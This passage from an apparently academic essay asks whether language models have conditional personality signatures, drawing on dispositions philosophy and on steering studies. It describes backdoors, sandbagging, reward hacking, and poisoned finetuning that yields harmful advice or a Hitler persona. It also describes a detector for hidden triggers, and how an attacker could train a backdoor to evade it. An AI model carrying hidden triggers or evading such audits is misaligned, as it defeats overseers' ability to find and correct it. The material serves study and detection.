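All the changes were in the expected direction, though those for openness were tiny. At least 94% of the answers were still valid, an important check on steering. A rival method raised neurotic choices to 92.9%, but only 14.1% of its answers were usable.

One internal feature can therefore influence advice in many situations, including ones that the researchers hadn't used to find it. (They had kept only features that visibly changed at least one answer when steered, so some steering effect was expected.) This is causal evidence of a shared mechanism for a trait, but not for an if-then signature, because the percentages average over situations, which is what Mischel and Shoda objected to. The same average could result if neurotic choices became about 23 points more common in every situation, or if they became far more common in a few situations and no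 more common in the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the steered model on a range of social abilities. Making it more agreeable improved its anger management and ethical competence but hurt its performance on several tasks that call for acting on one's own behalf. A model that became equally agreeable in every situation would also do better on tasks where agreeableness helps and worse on tasks where it hurts, so these results don't by themselves show an if-then pattern.

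### One direction in four settings

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept four settings separate, in which the model decided for itself, gave everyday advice, gave advice about a task, or carried out a task. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 kinds of behavior, such as being organized, taking financial risks or yielding to pressure. In each, the model chose between two reasonable options, such as leaving the groceries in their bags or sorting them first.

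The researchers split the scenarios in half and compared the resulting profiles of 20 behaviors. Within a setting, a model's two profiles correlated at .93 on average. Between settings, the average correlation was .76, with a range of .37 to .97. Profiles for the two kinds of advice were the most alike, at .89, while those for when the model decided for itself and when it carried out a task correlated at only .63.

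The halves used different scenarios, so this agreement doesn't come from repeated wording. It doesn't establish a signature, though, because the profiles are across behaviors and still include what the models have in common. Nine models were tested in the same four settings, so someone could standardize the scores and test for signatures properly.

Liu and colleagues next looked for directions that control these behaviors, which they call behavioral mode axes. For each scenario they constructed two short rationales, one explaining the appeal of each option. If h is the model's average activations while processing a rationale, the axis is

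v = average over scenarios of (h for option A − h for option B)

scaled to a length of 1. To steer the model, they added c × v to its activations at one layer, where c sets the strength and direction of the push. The rationales weren't records of the models' own reasoning, so an axis represents a reason for acting in a certain way, whether or not the model normally acts for that reason.

The researchers built the axes only from scenarios in which the model decides for itself, then applied them in all four settings. Averaged over seven models and 20 behaviors, the models chose the target option 21.3% of the time without steering, 9.6% when steered away from it and 82.7% when steered toward it. The difference between steering toward and away was 79.6 percentage points in the setting used to build the axes, 73.8 for advice about tasks, 71.6 for everyday advice and 67.4 for carrying out tasks.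 Steering made almost none of the answers unreadable.

This is the strongest causal evidence here that models use shared mechanisms in different situations. If they had separate mechanisms for advising and acting, an intervention derived from one setting should have had little effect in another. The result also suggests an explanation close to CAPS, in which each setting activates the same internal unit to a different degree. A model could then behave differently when advising and acting even though both depend on the same axis.

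But strong steering shows only that an axis *can* control the choice. Without steering, the difference between advising and acting might arise somewhere else. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly each setting activates the axis without steering, then checking whether this predicts the model's choices. Each behavior also has its own axis, so the result shows that settings share an axis for the same behavior, but not that one unit in a network raises or lowers another, as the patient's anxiety strengthened her sense of threat.

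The same study shows why behavior alone is a poor guide to mechanism. When the researchers built axes from final answers instead of rationales, steering could produce the same choice with a different stated reason. In one scenario, both kinds of axis led Llama-3.1-8B to choose to leave its groceries in the bags, but it described this as spontaneous and flexible under the rationale-based axis and said it wasn't in the mood to unpack under the answer-based one. An observer recording only behavior, as at the summer camp, would have missed this difference. A model's explanation might not reflect what caused its choice, but a sparse autoencoder also linked the rationale-based axis to improvisation and the answer-based axis to indifference.

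### Finding a conditional without setting it off

Researchers who steer a model already know which behavior interests them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to find hidden if-then behaviors without knowing the trigger or the response, and without getting the model to produce them.

The researchers start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They finetune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations match the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain a rare trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the processing that the trigger sets off. The researchers then give both models new prompts and check whether their activations still differ at the last token of the prompt, before either model has begun to answer.

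One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test set contained 518 groups of 10 prompts, with each group on a different subject. For the group about Harry Potter in general, the difference between the models was 6.1 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts. For the group about obsession with a fictional franchise, it was 2.7 standard deviations above that level. A tester reading the highest-ranking groups could make a good guess at the trigger.

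They tested 12 suspects, using two measures of difference. These are the results for the one that compares the direction of the activations:

| Hidden behavior | Suspects | Standard deviations above normal on trigger prompts | Ranking score for the top 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors made for the study | 4 | 7.0 to 204.3 | .32 to .74 |
| Backdoors made by others | 4 | 14.9 to 205.1 | .30 to .68 |
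| Deliberately doing badly on tests | 1 | 26.3 | .83 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 22.5 | 1.00 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 1 | 5.0 | .26 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior come first, and about .01 or .02 on average if the order is random. It is a better guide to what an auditor would find than the figures in the third column, because producing those figures requires knowing the trigger. For 11 of the 12 suspects, at least one relevant group ranked in the top 10, but the method failed on DeepSeek.

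That success rate is probably too optimistic for general use. The researchers included a few groups close to the triggers because they thought any large collection of prompts would contain some. The reward-hacking model had received almost all of its recent training on tasks involving grading, so it might have stood out there even without a hidden behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues use the top 5% of groups as a threshold, which about 26 of the 518 would pass even in a model with no hidden behavior. They also don't expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts, since such a string has no related subjects that could reveal it. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

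An attacker who knew about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. When the researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest version lowered the telltale group's rank from 1st to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They haven't tested this on other backdoors.

The evidence is correlational, since nobody changes the suspect model's activations to test their effect, but it suggests that a conditional can affect a model's processing on prompts that don't trigger it. If the conditional were stored like a list entry for one exact cue, it would not affect prompts on neighboring subjects. However, the training data for the researchers' own backdoors included prompts that were close to the trigger but that the model had to answer normally, and this could account for some of the difference on neighboring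 prompts.

### Asking the model

Testers would have much less work if a model could tell them which cues trigger its behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) finetuned models to make risky or cautious economic choices, or to get the user to say a certain word. The models could describe these policies afterwards, even though none of the training examples did. Betley and colleagues also found that models could attribute different policies to the right personas, which is a simple kind of if-then knowledge.

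Backdoors were harder for models to report. According to a post about the research, also called *Tell me about yourself*, models could sometimes identify whether they had a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent, but by default they couldn't directly state the trigger.

Later work tries to train this ability. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a backdoored model to reason about its own behavior and state its trigger. Success would show that the weights contain enough information about the trigger for training to turn it into a description, but not that a model without this training could give that description when asked.

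*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) looked at what changes inside a model that can describe its learned behavior. A very small addition to the weights was enough to produce the ability, and a single steering direction could reproduce the full behavioral effect. This is causal evidence, but the representations were specific to each domain, so it gives little support to the idea of one general self-model that tracks all the model's tendencies.

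Evidence from questionnaires suggests less self-knowledge. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared 12 chat models' descriptions of themselves with their behavior on tasks from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance.

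These figures are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they seem. The researchers analyzed each language model separately, using repeated runs with different system prompts and temperatures. A model that described itself accurately and behaved the same way on every run would show no association, because its results would not vary. The human pattern may also be the wrong standard, since a trait could be linked to different behavior in a model than in a person.

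Their experiment with personas avoids the first problem. A prompt describing an agreeable character made models rate themselves as much more agreeable, but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. Persona prompts can change choices, though. In the advice test by Zhang and colleagues, one such prompt raised extraverted choices from 44.6% to 57.2%, and the opposite prompt lowered them to 21.5%.

Liu and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their choices in scenarios and found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the reverse for impulsiveness, so there doesn't seem to be a simple way to correct a model's self-description to estimate its behavior well.

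Neither questionnaire comparison includes questions about the models' own if-then patterns. At Carleton, students who called themselves consistent did have more stable profiles. In a similar test, researchers could ask models which kinds of objection are most likely to make them give way, then compare the answers with their measured profiles. The students could remember how they usually behaved in the library and the dormitory, but a chat model in a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier ones, so an accurate answer would have to come from information stored in its weights during training.

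## Does the conditional belong to the model or to the prompt?

When a model finetuned on poisoned fish recipes gives a harmful answer about a fishing trip, both the training and the question helped produce it, and changing either would probably have made the answer harmless. Some experiments can therefore seem to prove that the behavior comes from the model, and others that it comes from the prompt.

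### Two experiments, two contrasts

A researcher can test whether the conditional belongs to the model by keeping the prompt the same and changing the training. When Dubiński and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 and benign system prompts, only the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers. All the copies received the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the difference.

A researcher can argue for the prompt by keeping the model the same and changing the text. With the right system prompt, the same weights will produce a blunt editor, a patient tutor or a pirate, so the weights alone can't explain the differences between their answers. If an operator can get almost any behavior by choosing the right words, one can reasonably doubt that any of it is the model's own.

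These experiments don't contradict each other, because they explain different contrasts. One explains why this model gave a harmful answer when another model didn't. The other explains why the model gave a harmful answer to this question and not to a different one. Suppose the original GPT-4o never gives harmful answers to the bored user on the fishing trip. The rates of harmful answers would then be:

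| | No mention of fishing | Fishing trip |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Finetuned GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% |

The rate is 8.7% when both the weights and the prompt are changed, and 0% when only one or neither is. Each change therefore makes a difference of 8.7 percentage points when the other is present. These differences can't be shares of the result, because they would add up to 17.4 points, twice the rate that needs explaining. The whole effect is an interaction, since (8.7 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 8.7, so it can't be divided into a part from the model and a part from the prompt.

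In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis discusses a similar case, in which a yellow disc would give a person a sensation of yellow if the two came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to influence the person, that the person is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the pair is disposed to react when its parts meet. Lewis thinks it doesn't matter which we say in straightforward cases. Likewise, the finetuned GPT-4o can be disposed to answer the fishing question harmfully, and the question can be disposed to draw harmful answers from that model.

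Researchers can learn more about either the model or the prompt by holding it fixed and varying the other. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, work on many models, so those prompts are worth studying in their own right. The fishing question seems to be dangerous only with a model that has unusual training, so in that case the model's weights are more interesting than the prompt.

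### Finks, masks and mimics

On the simple definition, a thing's disposition is what it would do if the stimulus occurred. Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample to this definition, and most of them have close counterparts in AI products.

C. B. Martin described one kind in 1994. He imagined a dead wire connected to an "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so the simple definition wrongly counts it as live. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Lewis points out that a fast circuit breaker comes close to doing this. A disposition is finkish if the thing that should reveal it makes it disappear.

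A prompt doesn't change the weights of an ordinary chat model, so it can't act as a fink on them. But something similar can happen in a product that sends most messages to a cheap model and any question about weapons to a more careful one. The cheap model might be disposed to give dangerous advice about weapons but never show it, because it never receives those questions. A tester with access only to the product wouldn't discover the disposition.

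Masks, by contrast, leave the disposition in place. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck, because the packing only blocks the process that leads from striking to breaking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Mark Johnston described such cases in 1992, as did Alexander Bird in 1998, who called them antidotes. The closest counterpart for a language model is a content filter that deletes the model's harmful answers before the user sees them.

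A mimic makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. When the Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, he comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it is not fragile.

Harding and Sharadin (2024) give an example in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add. To test whether the model is adding, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the prompt in two ways. If it is adding, its answer should change when the prompt changes in a way that matters to addition, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the change is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" instead of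 the symbol. This model would presumably keep answering 57 after the numbers changed, so it isn't adding.

The same test works for apparent signs of character. If a user asks a model to repeat "I hate everyone" and it does, the user can replace "hate" with "love". The model will probably repeat that too, which shows that it tends to repeat what it is asked to repeat, not that it hates anyone.

Lewis revised the simple definition to deal with finks. On his account, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. For a language model, B would be some aspect of the weights. The revised definition is correct for the cheap model, which would have given dangerous advice if it had answered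 the question.

Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, says that Lewis's account solves the problem of finks but not that of masks, and proposes a repair. The content filter is a less difficult case than the glass, though, because the model does write the harmful answer. If writing the answer counts as the response, the disposition has manifested and the filter only hides the result, but the filter is a true mask if the response is the user's receiving harmful advice.

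Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue that the simple definition needs no repair. In their view, the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. By the same reasoning, a filtered chatbot isn't disposed to give users harmful advice, though it would be with the filter switched off. That description is sensible, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to publish the weights, because other people could run them without the filter.

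### Is a system prompt a stimulus, a mask or a change in the thing?

A system prompt is harder to classify than a content filter because it affects the model's internal processing. If the disposition belongs to the weights, the system prompt is part of the stimulus, since it reaches the model as tokens, like the user's message, and leaves the weights unchanged. On this view, a system prompt changes the stimulus but never removes a disposition from the model.

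Some system prompts look more like masks. In the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on Hitler's biography without inoculation, an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying stopped the models from claiming to be Hitler. The weights hadn't changed, so the claims would return if an operator removed the instruction. But packing material masks a glass's fragility by lying between the glass and the hammer, whereas this instruction works through the same weights that would otherwise have produced the claim. A better comparison is a man who tends to lose his temper but also tends to restrain himself when children are in the room.

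Philosophers disagree about whether one of an object's dispositions can mask another. Choi thinks it can't, and that an object therefore isn't fragile if something in its own makeup would stop it from breaking when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics of this view, including Randolph Clarke and Lauren Ashwell.

This matters for safety training. Suppose a model normally refuses to help build weapons, but an odd phrase makes it help. On a view like Choi's, the model isn't disposed to help with ordinary requests, but it is disposed to help with requests that contain the phrase. His critics could say that the model is disposed to help and that its tendency to refuse masks this. Both descriptions predict the same answers, but the critics' description suggests that other phrases might also get past the refusal, so it is probably the more useful starting point for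 a tester.

The third possibility is that the system prompt changes the thing itself. Dispositions come and go, as Lewis notes, and annoyances can make a man irascible. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give a stronger reason to treat text this way. They discuss agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent is driven by GPT-3.5 and has a written backstory and a growing file of memories. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent went on to invite every resident and ask what activities they would like.

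Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for an agent's desire is the sentence that states it in the agent's memory. If they are right, deleting the sentence would delete the desire. The sentence also keeps the agent's behavior consistent over many conversations, which the word "stimulus" would fail to capture. All the agents in Smallville use the same model, so their different texts must account for most of the lasting differences between them.

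Lewis's principle that exact duplicates have the same dispositions applies only after someone has decided what object has the disposition. In his example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will cast a protective spell if anyone strikes it. Lewis concludes that the glass is just as fragile as the others from its production line, because it is exactly like them. Two copies of the same weights are also exactly alike, so they should have the same dispositions whatever system prompts they receive. But two residents of Smallville aren't duplicates if each is counted as the weights plus a written description, because their descriptions differ.

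Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed in every evaluation. In their account, the model is the core function that the weights compute, and the prompt is a background condition, like the lighting in a room where someone is trying to spot forged vases. But if an airline's chatbot always runs with the same system prompt, their rule seems to make that prompt part of the model. They regard the choice of what to count as part of the model as largely a matter of convention.

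Whether the conditional belongs to the model or to the prompt is a matter of convention, but the choice has practical consequences. Someone about to publish a model's weights needs to know how the model responds to system prompts that the developer would never write. A passenger using an airline's chatbot needs to know only how the model responds with the airline's prompt in place, and that information, even if accurate, could be nearly useless to the publisher.

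Another answer draws on Jennifer McKitrick's 2003 argument that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend on a thing's surroundings. A city can stop being vulnerable when its inhabitants build a fortress around it, even if nothing inside the city changes. A key can lose its power to open a door when someone changes the lock. Similarly, a set of weights could be disposed to insult users in one product and not in another.

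Treating the disposition as an extrinsic property of the weights avoids redefining the model whenever an operator edits a system prompt. It also fits how people talk about risk, since they may call a model safe in one product and unsafe in another. The drawback is that the weights could gain or lose such a disposition without being changed. Extrinsic dispositions are therefore of little use for distinguishing one model from another, which is what a signature should do.

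### If every prompt reveals a disposition

The weights determine the probability of every response to every prompt, so the simple definition gives a model an enormous number of dispositions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible prompts of just 10 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish that nobody will ever type. If a model has a disposition for each one, calling these dispositions seems to add nothing to a list of inputs and outputs.

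Harding and Sharadin's hypothetical model UNIFORM, which ignores the prompt and picks every token at random, makes the problem worse. With the same vocabulary, it would produce any particular 10-token answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. It therefore has some chance of threatening the user or solving a difficult equation, but it would be silly to call it threatening or good at mathematics.

Having many dispositions is not a problem in itself, because one underlying property can explain them all. A glass is disposed to break when struck with a spoon on a Tuesday and when struck with a fork on a Wednesday, and its molecular structure explains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "multi-track" for dispositions with many stimulus-response pairs. For example, the force on an electron varies with its distance from another charge, and a single law covers every distance. A disposition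 is therefore worth naming if it summarizes many pairs that have something in common. "Gives harmful answers about the sea" would be a good summary if questions about boats, harbors and seafood all led to harmful answers, but a bad one if only a single sentence did.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where each case is a completely specific scenario. For a language model, a case could be an exact prompt together with a particular random draw. A rate of 8.7% would then be the proportion of cases in which the model gives a harmful answer.

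One objection to their theory is that the number of cases is usually infinite, which makes proportions hard to define. This applies only partly to language models, because a maximum prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite. Researchers still have to decide how much weight to give each prompt. If all strings counted equally, the rate would mostly describe the model's response to gibberish. This is why Ward and colleagues include a distribution of inputs in their definition of a trait.

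The suitable proportion depends on the behavior. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success before they credit a model with most abilities, but they note that a single situation might be enough to worry about when the ability is producing hate speech. A rate of 8.7% would be alarming for dangerous recommendations, even though a model that added correctly that often would be useless as a calculator.

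### Which dispositions are worth attributing

Researchers could narrow the list of dispositions by checking whether a pattern survives rewording. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel treats this kind of robustness as central to both beliefs and personality traits. Someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous will generally say so if asked, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. On this view, the belief is nothing more than the whole pattern of such dispositions, including dispositions to have certain thoughts and feelings. Schwitzgebel thinks extraversion works the same way.

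To avoid the question of whether language models are conscious, Schwitzgebel defines a "belief*" that requires no experience. A model has one if, among other things, it consistently gives the same answer when asked, rarely contradicts that answer, relies on it where relevant and doesn't abandon it without new evidence. When Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, its answer was iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. It doesn't seem to have had a belief* about this, although models generally do much better on questions such as what the capital of France is.

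By this standard, a reaction to one exact sentence isn't a trait, but it can still be a disposition. For example, a model with a backdoor might respond only to a specific password. Testing with reworded prompts shows how broad a disposition is, so a reaction that disappears when the prompt is reworded may still reflect a narrow one.

A second check is whether the pattern extends to cases outside the training data. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who can tell real Ming vases from fakes, but only because he has memorized the answers for those particular vases. A model that poisoned only the fish recipes from its training data would be a bit like Kevin. The harmful reply to the bored user shows more than memory, since the recipe data contained no answers to questions about boredom.

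Comparing a model with other models helps show whether a conditional is a signature, which must set the model apart. A disposition can be shared, just as every glass on a shelf may be fragile. Agreement between models also doesn't show that the prompt alone caused the behavior, since the models may have had similar training.

It also matters how much of the behavior the prompt specifies. A researcher can test this by changing the relevant part of the prompt and checking whether the response changes to match. If "Answer in French" becomes "Answer in Italian", a capable model will switch to Italian. The fishing question contains no request for harm that a researcher could replace with a request for kindness, so the link between fishing and harm must come from somewhere else, and training is the obvious source.

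This last check can't settle the question alone either. A model might give a strange answer by accident, and then neither the prompt nor any lasting tendency would explain much. But if a pattern recurs with new wording, doesn't appear in other models and goes well beyond what the prompt specifies, the prompt is a poor explanation for it.

### Strong situations

In the 1970s, the personality psychologist Mischel distinguished between strong and weak situations to explain why some behavior reveals little about the person. In a strong situation, nearly everyone interprets what is happening in the same way and expects the same response to be best. They also have good reasons to respond that way and the skills to do it. The usual example is a red traffic light, where drivers with very different personalities stop, so stopping reveals little about any of them. In a weak situation, such as a party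 with no obvious rules, people have more room to differ.

A clear, harmless instruction is a strong situation for modern chat models because post-training has taught them to follow instructions, so most of them will do the same thing. The strength of the situation depends on the model as well as the words. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming file, so even a plain request can become a weak situation.

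Standardized scores can mislead researchers who measure signatures in strong situations. Suppose that, when told to answer in French, a group of models complies 99% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A model that complies 98% of the time gets a standardized score of −2, which looks very unusual even though no user would notice the difference. Researchers should therefore report the raw rates as well.

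A large departure from the norm in a strong situation, however, is informative about the individual, as when a driver regularly runs red lights. Some inoculated copies of GPT-4.1 took on the Hitler persona under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters." That instruction should make the persona less likely in any model that follows it, so the result is highly informative about the copies and their training.

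Weak situations are the better place to look for ordinary differences. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes experiments in which Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The rules don't specify how generous to be. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. After playing the proposer, ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder.

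These look like if-then patterns, and the models had the same opportunity to show them. The game still needs repeating with different wording and stories to test whether the patterns belong to the models or to the prompt.

William Cooper and Michael Withey argued in 2009 that psychologists had widely accepted the distinction between strong and weak situations on surprisingly little evidence. The distinction is easier to test with language models. A researcher could make an instruction gradually vaguer, from "answer in French" to "answer in whatever language seems best", and measure whether the models' answers differ more from one another.

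### A disposition need not be part of a personality

Even if a model has a stable and unusual response to some cue, that response may not be part of its personality. A man who sneezes whenever he is near a cat has a disposition, and it may distinguish him from the rest of his family, but his friends wouldn't mention it if asked what sort of person he is.

CAPS explains why, because in Mischel and Shoda's theory a situation affects people through what it means to them, and that meaning is connected to their beliefs, feelings and goals. Cat hair makes the man sneeze whatever he believes about cats. Likewise, a random password that makes a model write insecure code may not be connected to anything else in the model. The trigger would matter for safety, but there would be little reason to call it part of the model's personality.

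Even so, an arbitrary cue can acquire meaning. A song that has nothing to do with grief might make a woman quiet and generous because she heard it at her father's funeral. Her reaction draws on memories and attachments that also affect the rest of her life. Training might connect a meaningless string to other parts of a model in a similar way. To show this, researchers would have to find that the string and several meaningful cues activate the same internal states, and that these states affect more than one kind of behavior.

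For Schwitzgebel, to have a trait is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. Anything with the same pattern as an extravert would be just as extraverted, whatever its internal structure. This makes it easier to attribute traits to language models, although his full account also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Mischel and Shoda, by contrast, want a theory of what produces the pattern. Two models could therefore have the same trait in Schwitzgebel's sense while only one had anything like a CAPS network.

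Goldstein and Levinstein raise a more basic doubt about whether language models have dispositions stable enough for beliefs and desires. They consider sensitivity to prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have them, and suggest two replies. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a good poem. Alternatively, the different behaviors might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

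If each conversation is a separate agent, a pattern across conversations would be a fact about the weights that produce them all, not the personality of any one agent. If the conversations share one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, the pattern could belong to a single personality, since pleasing a chess player and pleasing a poet require different behavior. But that goal fits almost any helpful answer, and it doesn't explain why a bored user would get dangerous advice. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière, who argues that current alignment methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. On that view, a model might have thousands of dispositions without having a coherent character.

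Zare (2026), in the preprint *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a much stricter standard for character. Drawing on Aristotle, Zare treats character as a stable, integrated organization of emotional dispositions. It requires a history in which episodes accumulate, a model of oneself that connects this history to lasting values, and bodily regulation that gives the system something of its own at stake. An ordinary chatbot lacks at least the bodily regulation, so even a perfectly stable signature wouldn't give it character in this sense. Zare also argues that developers can't infer alignment from approved answers alone and need evidence that good dispositions last when conditions and incentives change. Developers could accept this advice without accepting the theory of character.

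### Local traits and the dispute about virtue

Philosophers have had a similar argument about human virtue. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris used experiments from social psychology to argue that few people have broad traits such as honesty or courage. In a 1972 study, people who had just found a coin in a phone booth were far more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. Doris argued that if compassion depends on such minor luck, it isn't the robust trait that many accounts of virtue require.

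Doris did allow for local traits, which are stable but limited to particular circumstances. Someone might reliably be brave when sailing with friends in rough weather, but not especially brave anywhere else. This seems to describe many conditionals in language models well. The finetuned GPT-4o would have a local trait of giving harmful advice about fishing trips, and calling the model "misaligned" would be as misleading as calling the sailor "courageous".

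Nancy Snow used CAPS to defend virtue in *Virtue as Social Intelligence* (2010). She argued that the experiments classified situations by their outward features, but people may behave consistently across situations that mean the same thing to them. The sailor might be brave whenever friends depend on him, whether or not he is on a boat. Snow also argued that people can extend a narrow disposition to new situations through reflection and effort, so a local trait could develop into a virtue.

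A defender of broader model traits could borrow the first part of her argument. Perhaps GPT-4o's trigger is anything that resembles its training data, rather than fishing specifically, in which case some apparently unrelated questions would have the same effect. But this kind of explanation can fit any result, because whenever a model behaves differently in two situations, someone can always claim that it must have represented them differently. Testing that claim requires independent evidence of how the model represents the situations, such as the internal similarity that Kwon and colleagues used to predict the strength of a trigger.

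The second part of Snow's argument is harder to apply to language models. A person can notice that she is patient at work and short-tempered at home, and decide to change. A chat model with fixed weights can make the same kind of decision during a conversation, but that decision will not affect the next conversation unless someone stores the text or uses it in training.

Doris could also accept the evidence for signatures, since a signature might be just a collection of local traits. The summer-camp data show that children's patterns of aggression were somewhat stable, but not that a common structure produced them or that any child was virtuous. Evidence that steering a single direction can change a language model's behavior in several settings gives some support for a shared structure, though not specifically for the fishing pattern.

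### Four cases

In the table's examples, the assigned persona is the blunt editor, and the formatting cue is the pair of markers that triggered the Hitler persona in GPT-4.1.

| | Survives rewording | Extends to new questions | Distinguishes the model | How much the prompt specifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to answer in French | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Almost everything |
| Assigned persona | Mostly | Yes | In the details | The main trait |
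| Fishing cue | To some extent | Yes, on limited evidence | Very likely | The topic, not the harm |
| Formatting cue | Unclear | Yes | Yes | The format, not the persona |

The order to answer in French is the strongest example for the view that the conditional belongs to the prompt, because someone who sees a French answer to it learns almost nothing about this model in particular. But models learn to follow orders through training, so the answer does reveal a disposition of the model, though one that nearly all chat models share. If a Gaperon model switched to French after its Latin phrase, the output might be identical, but only the model's training could explain the connection, because the phrase contains no order to use French.

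The blunt editor's behavior can belong partly to the prompt and partly to the model. The operator asked for bluntness, and it goes away when the operator deletes the request. But the operator didn't specify whether to be harder on poems than on business plans, or what to do if the writer is upset. Those details depend on the weights and may differ between models. A researcher could give several models the same description of the editor and look for signatures in the behavior it doesn't specify.

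Those who attribute the conditional to the prompt could add that an actor's performance isn't evidence of the actor's own character. Schwitzgebel makes a similar exception for someone preparing to play a character who likes plaid dungarees. This argument is persuasive if the model plays the editor only temporarily. It is less persuasive if a product always runs with the instruction, because its users never see the model without it, and for them the editor's habits are the product's habits.

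The fishing cue suggests that the conditional belongs to the model, since the user didn't ask for anything harmful and the matched question without fishing produced no harmful answers. The strongest objection is that the evidence is thin, since it comes from only three selected questions. The small sample is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't make the prompt a better explanation of the harmful answers that did occur.

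It is much less certain that the fishing pattern is part of a personality, and for now it looks like a local trait. The case for a personality would be stronger if questions about the sea also made the model more deceptive or hostile in other ways, because that would suggest that the cue activates something more general than a habit of giving dangerous advice.

The response to the formatting cue is even more clearly a disposition of the model, because the markers are connected to Hitler only through the training examples that put them together. The model has this disposition even when nothing triggers it, just as a glass in a cupboard is still fragile. Someone who favors the prompt could reply that the model identifies as ChatGPT in ordinary conversations, so an operator who never uses the markers will never meet the other persona. That is a good reason not to describe the default assistant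 as Hitler-like, but it doesn't show that the disposition is absent.

The switch is still a poor candidate for a personality trait, because the markers probably have no significance apart from their place in the model's training. But they bring out a persona with a biography and opinions, and that persona might have if-then patterns of its own, such as boasting when flattered and raging when contradicted. A researcher could test this by leaving the markers in place and varying only what the user says.
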